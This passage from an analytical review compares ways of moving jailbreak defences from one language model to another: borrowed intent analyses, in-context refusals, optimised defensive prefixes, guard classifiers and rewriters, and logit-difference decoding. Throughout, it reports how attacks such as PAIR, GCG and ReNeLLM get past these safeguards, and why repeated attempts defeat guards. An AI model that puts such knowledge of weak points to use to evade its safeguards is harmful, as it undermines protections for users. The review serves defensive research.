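No prompt-based defence brought Qwen below 89%, but training brought it to 22%, nearly level with Llama. So Qwen can learn to refuse after an intent statement. It just doesn't do so reliably without the training. A borrowed statement tells the recipient the intent but doesn't teach it how to answer afterwards, and Qwen seems to have needed that lesson. (Why a model might recognise harm and still comply is a matter of its own training, which a later section takes up.)

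The scoring rule may have exaggerated the gap. Suppose each reused prompt has an independent probability $p$ of getting past the borrowed statement. A request with $N$ such prompts then counts as broken with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is 10%, a request with three reused prompts is broken 27% of the time and one with twelve is broken 72%. PAIR made 15 parallel attempts per round, and $N$ is the number that succeeded, so an easily broken model probably contributes more prompts per request to the transfer test. This alone could explain some of Qwen's poor result. It also makes GPT-4.1-mini's near-perfect result more impressive than it first looks, because all of a request's prompts had to fail.

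### Why the near-perfect result needs a harder test

Yeo and colleagues report reusing old prompts instead of running PAIR again. When PAIR was run afresh against GPT-4.1-mini's own Intent-FT version, it succeeded on 40% of requests. The unmodified GPT-4.1-mini, given a borrowed statement, had almost no failures on the reused prompts. Together these figures give a recovered share of about 1.7, which would mean that reading a borrowed statement protected the model far better than training did. That is hard to believe. More likely, the reused prompts were a much weaker attack because nobody had adjusted them to the defence.

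The evidence is mixed on whether such prompts are also brittle, failing when any text at all is added. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons included SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers, without analysing intent. It cut DAN's ASR from 48.4% to 13.5% on Vicuna-7B and from 60.0% to 17.3% on Vicuna-13B, so those jailbreaks evidently were brittle. It barely helped against AutoDAN, an automated attack that produces readable prompts, lowering the ASR on Vicuna-7B only from 100% to 98.5%. PAIR's prompts are also readable, which suggests that they would survive small changes.

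Qwen's result serves as an accidental control. If adding any text to a PAIR prompt made it fail, Qwen would also have appeared well protected. It did not, so at least the prompts that had succeeded against Qwen could still work with text added. The same may not hold for GPT-4.1-mini, because PAIR developed the prompts for that model separately. Adding a few irrelevant words to those prompts would have shown whether it does.

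An adaptive test would run PAIR against the donor and recipient together. The attacker needs only the recipient's reply and its score to keep improving a prompt, so it doesn't have to see the intent statement. Some prompts could succeed even though the donor states the intent correctly, because the recipient still gives a harmful answer. This seems to be common with Qwen. Other prompts could lead the donor to report an innocent purpose. The recipient would then have only its ordinary defences, which PAIR beats at least 88% of the time in these models, and the false statement might make a harmful answer more likely than no statement would.

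### Format, instructions or content

Zhang and colleagues did not run their placeholder control on the swapped analyses. With ordinary Intention Analysis, the attack success rate on 320 DAN prompts stayed below 10% even when they replaced every intention with "[secret]" or random tokens.

This limits how much the content of the swapped analyses can have contributed. If the 10% ceiling holds for Vicuna-13B, a meaningless analysis has a recovered share of at least (54.7 − 10) / (54.7 − 0.64), or 83%. The analyses from Vicuna-7B had a share of 98.9%, so at most 16 points of that can be due to their content about the request. The content could still matter in absolute terms, since reducing the attack success rate from nearly 10% to about 1% would stop most of the attacks that got past the format alone.

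The researchers explain the result by analogy with in-context learning, where a model learns a task from worked examples in its prompt. Earlier work found that random labels in those examples do little harm to performance as long as the format is right. The analogy seems strained to me.

In-context learning uses several examples about other inputs, while Intention Analysis uses a single exchange about the request the model will answer.

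A simpler possible explanation is the safety wording of the two instructions, which stays in the conversation after the intention is removed. Vicuna also tends to add refusals to its analyses, and these may have stayed too. The researchers describe replacing the "recognized intentions" but do not specify what happened to the sentences after them. A conversation containing "the intention is [secret], but I cannot fulfil this request" would still protect a model.

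Zhang and colleagues' attention measurements are consistent with the instructions causing much of the effect. Attention is how a model weighs the earlier parts of a text while writing the next token. On DAN, Vicuna-13B's attention to the jailbreak text was much lower across all layers with Intention Analysis than without it, and they think this is why the method works. But the drop already appears in the first step, before the model has written any intention. Attention weights also add up to one for each token the model writes, so adding any text tends to reduce attention to the jailbreak.

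A model can even get the intention wrong and still refuse. In one of the paper's examples, a businessman wants to clear residents out of a neighbourhood "by any means necessary". ChatGLM-6B describes his intention as seeking guidance on demolition that ensures the residents' safety and well-being, then declines to help.

These results don't show that a recipient can cope with wrong statements in general, because random tokens state no intention at all. The errors that matter in practice are fluent and plausible, such as when a model accepts the cover story and reports that the user is writing a novel. Neither team tested how a recipient responds to such a statement.

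A better control would swap the statements around, giving each request a statement that the donor wrote for a different harmful request. The length, tone and warnings would all stay the same, and only the match between statement and request would change. A few more variants would separate the other explanations:

| Text given to the recipient | If it protects as well as the full analysis |
|---|---|
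| Statement written for another harmful request | An alarming tone is enough, and accuracy adds nothing |
| Statement written for a harmless request | The format or the surrounding instructions do the work |
| Correct statement with every refusal removed | Knowing the intent is enough for this recipient |
| Refusal with the intent removed | The donor's refusal is what transfers |
| Correct statement without any safety instructions | The reminders are unnecessary |

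The experimenter should also attach statements of harmful intent to harmless requests. If the recipient starts refusing these requests, it is acting on the statement, and the increase in refusals indicates how much over-refusal a mistaken donor would cause. Neither cross-model experiment measured over-refusal in the recipient.

### Refusals borrowed as examples

A donor's refusals of other requests can also be put in the prompt on their own. In-Context Defence opens the conversation with a couple of harmful requests and safe replies, in the hope that the model will continue the pattern. Yeo and colleagues used it as a baseline, with two requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions. Because Llama-3.1-8B wrote the safe replies for all three models, the tests on Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini were transfer experiments, though Yeo and colleagues did not present them that way.

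Llama's refusals did not protect Qwen. With them, PAIR's success rate went from 99% to 100%, the suffix attack's from 99% to 98%, and DeepInception's from 63% to 68%. The same refusals helped GPT-4.1-mini more, cutting DeepInception's success rate from 86% to 58% and the suffix attack's from 63% to 12%, though PAIR still succeeded on 94% of requests. When Llama was given its own refusals, they helped substantially only against DeepInception, whose success rate fell from 49% to 20%. The refusals therefore protected GPT-4.1-mini better than they protected Llama, at least against the suffix attack, so a mismatch between donor and recipient can't be the main reason they fail elsewhere.

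However, adding the two short refusals to GPT-4.1-mini's prompt lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 61.8% to 34.4%. Its scores on ARC-Challenge and GSM8K hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of defence on older models, with equally uneven results. On DAN, it reduced the attack success rate from 14.7% to 0.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 60.0% to 53.9% for Vicuna-13B. Examples of refusal appear to help most when the model receiving them was already inclined to refuse.

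### Defensive prompts optimised on one model

Defensive text doesn't have to make sense to a reader. A developer with access to a model's weights can search for the string that makes that model most likely to refuse, then paste it into the prompts of other models. The greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack searches for a string with the opposite effect, making a model more likely to comply, and strings found on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

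*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) proposes a defensive prefix that developers put in front of every user prompt. The search keeps two strings, an attack $a$ and a defence $d$, and alternates between improving them. With $T_{\text{yes}}$ for a compliant reply, $T_{\text{no}}$ for a refusal and $\theta$ for the donor's weights, the two updates for a harmful request $q$ can be written as

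$$a \leftarrow \arg\min_{a}\; -\log p_\theta(T_{\text{yes}} \mid d, q, a), \qquad d \leftarrow \arg\min_{d}\; -\log p_\theta(T_{\text{no}} \mid d, q, a).$$

Each update lowers its own loss, so the paper calls the procedure a min-min optimisation. Alternating the updates keeps the defence from specialising in a single attack, because the attack changes as soon as the defence can counter it.

Strings consist of whole tokens, so the search cannot adjust them gradually as training adjusts weights. GCG instead uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would lower the loss, tries a batch of promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) tuned a defensive suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 25 AdvBench instructions, 500 steps and a batch size of 64. If the batch size counts candidate swaps,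 as it does in GCG, that comes to 32,000 candidates. The defender has to find one suffix for all requests, while the paper's GCG attacker could tailor a suffix to each instruction, using 500 steps and a batch size of 512, or 256,000 candidates, each time.

Neither update involves a recipient model, so a transferred prefix can work only if the recipient happens to react to the string as the donor did. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* reports that its prefix reduced the success of advanced attacks to nearly zero and transferred well between open and closed models. The *Robust Prompt Optimization* paper includes examples of jailbreaking and defending GPT-4-Turbo through ChatGPT's interface. Its GCG attacks on closed models were also strings optimised on an open model, so both the attack and the defence in those tests were transferred.

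A near-zero ASR against GCG is also less remarkable than it sounds, because a plain sentence can achieve it. Zhang and colleagues found that a handwritten reminder to be responsible reduced GCG's success rate from 87% to 1% on Vicuna-13B and from 88% to 0% on ChatGLM-6B. With the same reminder, AutoDAN still succeeded 83% of the time on Vicuna-13B and 66% on ChatGLM-6B. An optimised prefix would have to beat the handwritten reminder against AutoDAN to show that the optimisation helped.

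In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues optimised one GCG suffix on the two Vicunas together and tried it on all eight of their models, with very uneven results. It succeeded 83% and 87% of the time on the Vicunas and 88% on ChatGLM-6B, but 35% on MPT-30B-Chat, 10% on DeepSeek-67B-Chat, 1% on GPT-3.5 and never on the two Llama chat models. Attack strings are an imperfect guide to defensive ones, because an attack has to overcome the recipient's safety training, while a defensive string works in the same direction as that training. Defensive strings might therefore transfer more easily than attacks to well-trained models, in which case they would help least on the models that most need help.

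Handwritten instructions have an advantage here because their exact wording matters less. When Zhang and colleagues tried two rewordings of their prompts on SAP200, the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B stayed between 0.3% and 5.1%, compared with 73.4% with no defence. It varied even less on Vicuna-13B and ChatGLM-6B. A search that picks each token to suit one model doesn't select for text that still works when reworded.

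The relevant attacks have also changed over time. Yeo and colleagues left GCG out of their tests because it succeeded less than half the time on their three models even without an added defence. A prefix tuned against GCG-style strings therefore guards against an attack that newer models already resist fairly well. PAIR, which they still found highly effective, rewrites the whole request in ordinary language. A prefix that only makes refusal more probable may also strengthen the model's tendency to open with a stock refusal, and the template in Yeo and colleagues' suffix attack forbids those phrases.

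A proper transfer test would tune one prefix on the donor and another on the recipient, test both with new PAIR attacks, and include the handwritten reminder as a control. Tuning on two open models would take little compute, since the *Robust Prompt Optimization* search ran on a single A100 graphics processor.

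## Separate models that check or rewrite what another model reads and writes

A defensive prompt still relies on the recipient to refuse, which was the weak point with Qwen-2.5-7B. A guard model can block a harmful request whether or not the recipient would have refused it.

### Why the recipient's architecture matters little

An input check reads the request and decides whether to pass it to the recipient. An output check reads the answer, either when it is complete or token by token, and can cut it off. A query rewriter replaces the request with a safer one, while an answer rewriter edits the recipient's answer.

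For an input check, a simple inequality shows why almost any recipient will do. Take a fixed set of attack prompts $q$. Let $g(q)=1$ when the guard lets a prompt through, and let $J$ be the judge's verdict on the recipient's answer $R(q)$. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{guarded}} = \Pr[g(q)=1 \text{ and } J(q,R(q))=1] \;\le\; \Pr[g(q)=1].$$

The right-hand side depends only on the guard. If the guard stops 95% of the prompts, the ASR cannot exceed 5% on any recipient, however poor that model's safety training is. An output check is slightly less portable, because the guard has to recognise harm in whatever style the recipient uses.

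A small guard may still miss a disguised request that a large recipient understands. The guard also protects only the traffic its operator controls, so someone who downloads the recipient's weights can run the model without the guard.

### IntentionReasoner

Most guards label a request either safe or unsafe, which works poorly for ambiguous requests. *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that can rewrite such requests instead. The guard writes an analysis of the query's possible good and harmful intentions, then picks one of four labels (completely unharmful, borderline unharmful, borderline harmful or completely harmful) and writes a new version of the query. It rejects only completely harmful queries. One of the paper's borderline harmful examples asks for tips on privacy and on "not being tracked by enforcement authorities". The guard's analysis proposes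 steering this towards lawful ways of protecting privacy. The model that answers receives the rewritten query, so it doesn't have to draw any conclusion from the analysis.

The researchers took training queries from six safety datasets and one general instruction dataset, and had about 163,000 after removing near-duplicates. DeepSeek-V3 wrote an analysis, label and rewrite for each query. The researchers kept a label if it matched the one given by either of two existing guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. If neither matched, they supplied the correct label and regenerated the annotation. They then used supervised training on these examples to teach the guard the basic task.

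Reinforcement learning followed, on 24,000 queries. About 10,000 were cases where the guard had written an unsafe rewrite or missed a completely harmful query. The other 14,000 were harmless queries, arranged from easy to hard. The guard wrote eight outputs for each query, and each output's reward was the sum of five parts:

- The format reward is 1 if the analysis, label and rewrite each appear once in the right form.
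- The label reward is 1 for the correct label and 0.5 for certain near misses.
- The safety reward is 1 if WildGuard considers the rewritten query safe, or if the guard correctly leaves a completely harmful query alone.
- The utility reward comes from another model's score for the answer to the rewritten query. For harmless queries, that answer has to suit the original question.
- The length reward favours short rewrites and short responses.

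Training then favoured outputs whose total reward $R_i$ was above the average for the same query, using the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Shen and colleagues tested the result on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench using five attacks. The table gives, in per cent, the average ASR across the attacks. The other guards are open models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and GuardReasoner also writes out its reasoning.

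| Guard | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 40.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 45.2 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 30.8 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 8.8 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.8 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 5.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| IntentionReasoner 1.5B | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| IntentionReasoner 3B | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| IntentionReasoner 7B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

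For the better guards, the choice of recipient hardly matters. The undefended rates range from 40.0% to 74.4%, but with WildGuard in front, all four models end up between 4.8% and 6.4%. ShieldGemma lets so many prompts through that the recipient's own refusals still have a large effect. IntentionReasoner 7B started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as one of the recipients, and had no visible advantage there. (There is no recovered share to report, because nobody built a separate guard for each recipient as a native defence.)

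The ranking of the guards is less certain. Each average covers 250 attack prompts, so on Qwen, IntentionReasoner 7B failed once and WildGuard failed 14 times. Eleven of WildGuard's failures came from a single attack, ReNeLLM, on which IntentionReasoner 3B did slightly worse than WildGuard. The 1.5B version also beat the 3B version on all four recipients. The 7B guard averaged between 0% and 0.8% on each recipient after supervised training alone, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain the low rates.

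### What the tests counted

None of the attack prompts were developed against the guarded system. Shen and colleagues generated the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts against Qwen and reused them on other models. On undefended GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 2%, 0% and 14% of the time. Almost all of GPT-4o's 40% average came from ReNeLLM (84%) and FlipAttack (100%), for which the researchers used prompts released by the attacks' developers. The fall to 0.8% with the guard therefore shows mainly that the guard recognises two fixed collections of prompts.

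The over-refusal results are even harder to interpret. On six prompt-classification benchmarks, IntentionReasoner 7B had an over-refusal rate of 0.0%, against 20.4% for WildGuard. But WildGuard's rate counted every harmless query it labelled unsafe, while IntentionReasoner's counted only those it labelled *completely* harmful. IntentionReasoner could therefore call a harmless question borderline harmful and turn it into a different question without this counting as an over-refusal.

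On the most natural reading of the scoring rules, a guard that labels every query borderline harmful and rewrites it as a question about the weather would score perfectly on both safety and over-refusal. The label reward also slightly favours the borderline label, because calling a completely harmful query borderline earns half a point, while calling a borderline harmful query completely harmful earns nothing.

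IntentionReasoner is clearly much better than that imaginary guard. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of ordinary requests, Qwen's win rate rose from 36.1% to 41.3% when the 7B guard rewrote its queries. The gain disappeared after a correction for answer length (36.9% without the guard, 36.5% with it), and DeepSeek-V3's corrected rate fell from 66.3% to 62.5%. The researchers recommend that operators of large models rewrite only borderline queries. GPT-4o gave the rewrites of 200 borderline queries an average of 8.5 out of 10, but that score combined safety and usefulness. None of these figures measures how many harmless users got an answer to their original question.

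The choice of judges casts some doubt on the results. WildGuard supplied the safety reward during training and also judged whether rewritten queries were safe in the classification benchmarks, so some of the rise in F1 during reinforcement learning, from 93.8 to 99.4, may reflect the guard learning what WildGuard accepts. Llama Guard 3 judged the jailbreak tests and was also one of the guards being compared, so it may well have missed the same kinds of harm as a judge that it missed as a guard.

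### A stronger attack on the same kind of guard

In an appendix to the Intent-FT paper, Yeo and colleagues also tested guards and got a very different result. They protected Llama-3.1-8B with either OpenAI's moderation service, applied to both the request and the answer, or Llama Guard 3, which read the two together. The PAIR attack still succeeded on more than half of the requests with either guard. The moderation service also substantially increased refusals of the harmless XSTest prompts.

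In Shen and colleagues' experiments, Llama Guard 3 cut PAIR's success rate on the same recipient from 16% to 2%, stopping seven of the eight prompts that had worked. In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests without a defence, so the guard lowered the success rate by at most 37 percentage points. The two teams used different requests and judges, but the biggest difference is probably that Yeo and colleagues gave PAIR up to 45 attempts at each request.

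Repeated attempts could account for most of the gap. If a guard catches 95% of the prompts that would otherwise succeed and its misses are independent, about 5% of requests get through with one such prompt each, but about 54% get through with 15. Misses on prompts for the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the 54% figure would be lower in practice. Even so, a guard that stops nearly all single prompts can still fail often against an attacker who keeps trying. Yeo and colleagues do not specify whether they ran PAIR again on the guarded model or only filtered the prompts it had already produced. If they only filtered those prompts, an attack that adapts to the guard could succeed even more often.

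Neither study ran a comparable test on IntentionReasoner. Its guard also generates text after reading the attacker's prompt, so it could be open to manipulation. The guard's standing instructions tell it not to follow any instructions in the query, but the experiments did not measure how well that works.

### Correcting the answer afterwards

An answer rewriter lets the recipient respond first. In Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, this corrector is a small language model that reads the query $x$ and the original answer $y_o$ and writes a better answer $y_c$. Training minimises

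$$-\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the corrector's weights. The loss contains no term for the recipient, so training does not need access to it.

The researchers collected answers from several open models and had GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revise them according to written principles. They first trained the corrector to copy answers unchanged, then to make the revisions. The copying step matters because many answers need little or no correction. Editing an answer is easier than writing one from scratch, which may be why correctors with 2 to 13 billion parameters could improve the answers of much larger models.

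Ji and colleagues tested each corrector on 11 recipients, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The 7B corrector improved harmlessness for every recipient on both safety datasets, by an average of 23.8%. This figure compares corrected answers with the originals, so it does not measure a fall in ASR or show how well the corrector would work against jailbreaks.

The corrector's training data included answers from six of the 11 recipients. Averaged over both datasets, harmlessness improved by about 30% for those six and about 17% for the other five. The corrector therefore also works on recipients whose answers it was not trained on, though perhaps less well. Several of those five already had extensive safety training, which may explain some of the difference. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, gained 47% on one dataset and 71% on the other, compared with 2% and 4% for Llama2-70B-Chat.

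A corrector replaces the harmful answer, so unlike borrowed text in a prompt, it can help a recipient model that has no tendency to refuse.

The effect on helpfulness was mixed. The paper gives the 7B corrector's average gain as 68.9% in some places and 21.9% in others. The 21.9% figure is more relevant here because it matches the helpfulness results on the two safety datasets, while 68.9% matches the average of the results on empathy and dialogue reasoning. On one of the safety datasets, helpfulness fell by 5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat.

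### Classifiers in deployed systems

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed tests of guards under deliberate attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. They have a model without refusal training write example requests and answers for each category, then vary these using translation, paraphrase and known styles of attack. They use this dataset to train an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and can stop it midway. These classifiers cover only a few subjects, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their results don't carry over to harmful requests in general.

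For the first version, the researchers fine-tuned classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to protect that same model. They invited 405 people to attack the guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that worked on nearly all of ten test questions. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a strategy that made the model answer all ten in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this version was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

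A later version used classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). In an automated test on chemical weapons, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were against the first version, not this one.

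*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Some answers are recognisably harmful only when read with the request, so the new "exchange classifier" reads both. Later designs keep this idea but use a first stage that takes little compute to decide which exchanges need a more compute-intensive check. The cost column below shows compute relative to the older system, not to running the guarded model. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

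| System | Guarded model | Relative cost (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities / attack queries | Refusals of production traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050 |

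The guarded model changes from row to row. Cunningham and colleagues think this has little effect on their first comparison, because in earlier tests the system's robustness depended mostly on the classifier's. Their view fits the pattern in the IntentionReasoner experiments.

The cost reduction is impressive, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, a rate of 0.005 per thousand. With a single event, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older system's rate of 0.019. The researchers also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The claimed fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, takes its starting figure from the 2025 paper. In the new paper, the older system's refusal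 rate was only 0.073%.

Attacks that get past a guard may also make the recipient less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks on the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The large difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

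### One model behind different guards

Because the guard is separate, a developer can offer nearly the same model with different protections. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Claude Fable 5 is based on Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the general public because of its hacking ability. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have the same ability. When its filters flag a request, they can switch the user to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing.

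This arrangement depends heavily on accurate filters. Shortly after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though it soon worked normally. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce such errors. The company continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

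Anthropic had also added a new classifier that summer. It blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers a single known technique, so it gives little idea of how the classifier would perform against a new one.

### Cost and delay

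The saving in a two-stage guard comes from using the expensive stage rarely. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$ and a fraction $f$ of traffic goes on to the second, the total is

$$c = c_1 + f c_2.$$

In the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, the second stage used about three times as much compute per exchange as the first and handled about 10% of traffic. The total was about 1.3 times $c_1$. The first stage made up 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from there. OpenAI also uses two stages for biological content, the first being a fast classifier that checks only whether the subject is biology.

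Anthropic's production system replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the guarded model already computes. In the researchers' example, which uses Google's Gemma models, a probe on all 46 layers of the 27B model, each with 4,096 activations, needs about $2 \times 46 \times 4096 \approx 377{,}000$ operations per token. A separate 4B classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. If the older classifiers added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the production system would add less than 1%.

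A probe is less portable than a text classifier because its weights fit the activations of one model, and API users can't read those activations. Cunningham and colleagues trained an experimental probe on Claude Sonnet 4 using labels from a separate classifier, and the original labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. A developer could therefore reuse the same data to train a new probe for each recipient model.

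The delay a guard adds depends on where it acts and how much it writes. An input classifier may need to output only a single token. IntentionReasoner 7B writes 231 tokens per query on average, or 184 if it rewrites only borderline harmful queries, and the recipient cannot start on the final query until that text is finished. A streaming output classifier checks the answer while the recipient is writing it. An answer corrector such as Aligner needs the original answer before it can start, so a user may have to wait while two answers are written one after the other.

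### Blind spots that guards share

Several guards in a row help only if they miss different attacks. Suppose two guards miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. The share that gets past both is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If two models each miss 5% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, 0.25% of cases get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% get past both, about ten times as many.

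There are many reasons why different guards' errors might be correlated. Guards are often trained on the same public datasets, and some are trained on other guards' labels, as IntentionReasoner was on labels from Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Shen and colleagues found that every conventional guard did worst against ReNeLLM on Qwen, with attack success rates from 22% for WildGuard to 70% for ShieldGemma. These are totals for each attack, so they don't show whether the guards missed the same prompts.

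Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly, using about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Two text classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and the larger classifier did. Combining the two text classifiers helped modestly, while combining the larger one with the probe helped substantially, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. They chose the weights for each combination using the test set, which probably overstates both improvements, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

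## Correcting one model's word probabilities with those of safer models

A safer model can take part in the recipient's writing by changing how likely the recipient is to choose each next word, whereas a guard model judges the text from outside.

### The logit-difference rule

At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

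$$p(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)}}{\sum_v e^{s(v)}}.$$

Safety training changes the scores. If a developer has a small model in two versions, one from before the training and one from after it, subtracting the first version's scores from the second's gives the change that training made. The developer can then add that change to the scores of a large recipient that never had the training:

$$p(w) = \text{softmax}\left[s_{\text{recipient}}(w) + s_{\text{trained}}(w) - s_{\text{untrained}}(w)\right].$$

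The models repeat this at every token, and all three read the text written so far. (Developers can do a similar subtraction with the weights themselves, which a later section covers.)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a harmful request has just ended and only two opening words are possible.

| Scores | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Large recipient | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Small trained model | 0.5 | 2.5 |
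| Small untrained model | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Recipient + trained − untrained | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The recipient alone would open with "Sorry" about 12% of the time, and the correction raises this to about 82%. If the developer added the trained model's scores without subtracting the untrained model's, both words would total 3.5 and the probability of "Sorry" would be only 50%, because the total would also include the small model's original bias toward "Sure".

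Multiplying the difference by a factor $\alpha$ adjusts the strength of the correction. In the example, the probability of "Sorry" is 44% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 99% with $\alpha = 2$.

### Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning

Two groups applied this rule to large language models at about the same time. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived it from reinforcement learning. Suppose fine-tuning maximises a reward $r$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its pretrained version. The best possible result is then

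$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{pretrained}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right).$$

Conversely, any tuned model and its pretrained version imply a reward equal (up to a constant) to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Adding that reward to a larger pretrained model "emulates" fine-tuning the larger model. The derivation holds for whole answers, but applying it token by token is an approximation, because the exact version would need a sum over every possible answer.

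One experiment in the paper bears on safety. It mixed the implied rewards of two 7B models, one trained purely for helpfulness and the other purely for harmlessness, in different proportions. As the mixture shifted towards harmlessness, answers became smoothly less harmful but also less helpful, as judged by GPT-4. Applying the same mixtures to a 70B pretrained model gave a better trade-off. The paper shows this only as curves, and the test used 256 ordinary dialogue prompts, with no jailbreaks.

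Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and its pretrained version to correct the pretrained 13B and 70B Llama-2 models, and compared the results with Meta's own chat model at each size. They tested safety with ToxiGen, which gives a model a list of hateful statements about a group and measures how often it continues with similar statements.

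| Recipient | Version | Toxic continuations (%) | School mathematics, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Pretrained | 70.4 | 6.6 |
| | Proxy-tuned | 0.1 | 26.4 |
| | Native chat model | 0.0 | 32.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | Pretrained | 67.4 | 9.6 |
| | Proxy-tuned | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| | Native chat model | 0.0 | 51.8 |

The correction removed practically all the toxicity, but the test was too easy to reveal much about the transfer, because the 7B chat model also scored 0.0% by itself and the test included no attempts to trick the models. The mathematics scores are more informative about the drawback of using a small donor. At 70B, proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap between the pretrained model and the native chat model.

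Running three models one after another also slows generation. Liu and colleagues found that it took about 2.4 times as long as using the native 13B chat model, and about 1.5 times as long as using the 70B one. Running the three in parallel on three graphics processors took about as long as running a tuned model on one.

Mitchell and colleagues sped up the corrected 70B model with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and larger models check them all in one pass. The small tuned model is a good drafter because it predicts the same token as the corrected 70B model in most cases. On one set of questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The native 70B chat model, without a drafter, generated 9.3 tokens per second.

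### Correcting only the first two tokens

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) corrects only the first two tokens of a reply, then lets the recipient model write normally. If a reply that opens with a refusal usually stays a refusal, most of the later correction is unnecessary. The method builds on the observation that a jailbroken model often still ranks words such as "Sorry" among its most likely openings, just below "Sure".

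The donor is a copy of the recipient, fine-tuned for under a minute on at most 72 of the recipient's own refusals. At each of the first two steps, the method lists tokens that both models rank highly, until it has at least five, and scores them by

$$P(w) = p(w) + \alpha\left(p_{\text{donor}}(w) - p(w)\right), \qquad \alpha = 3.$$

This works on probabilities instead of logits. It needs no separate untrained model because the recipient itself is the donor's untrained version.

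On Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding reduced PAIR's attack success rate from 88% to 4% and DeepInception's from 100% to 0%. Generation took 7% longer, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of everyday instructions, fell from 6.70 to 6.63. The donor alone scored 3.46 because it refused so many harmless requests. Limiting its influence to two tokens preserved most of the recipient's usefulness.

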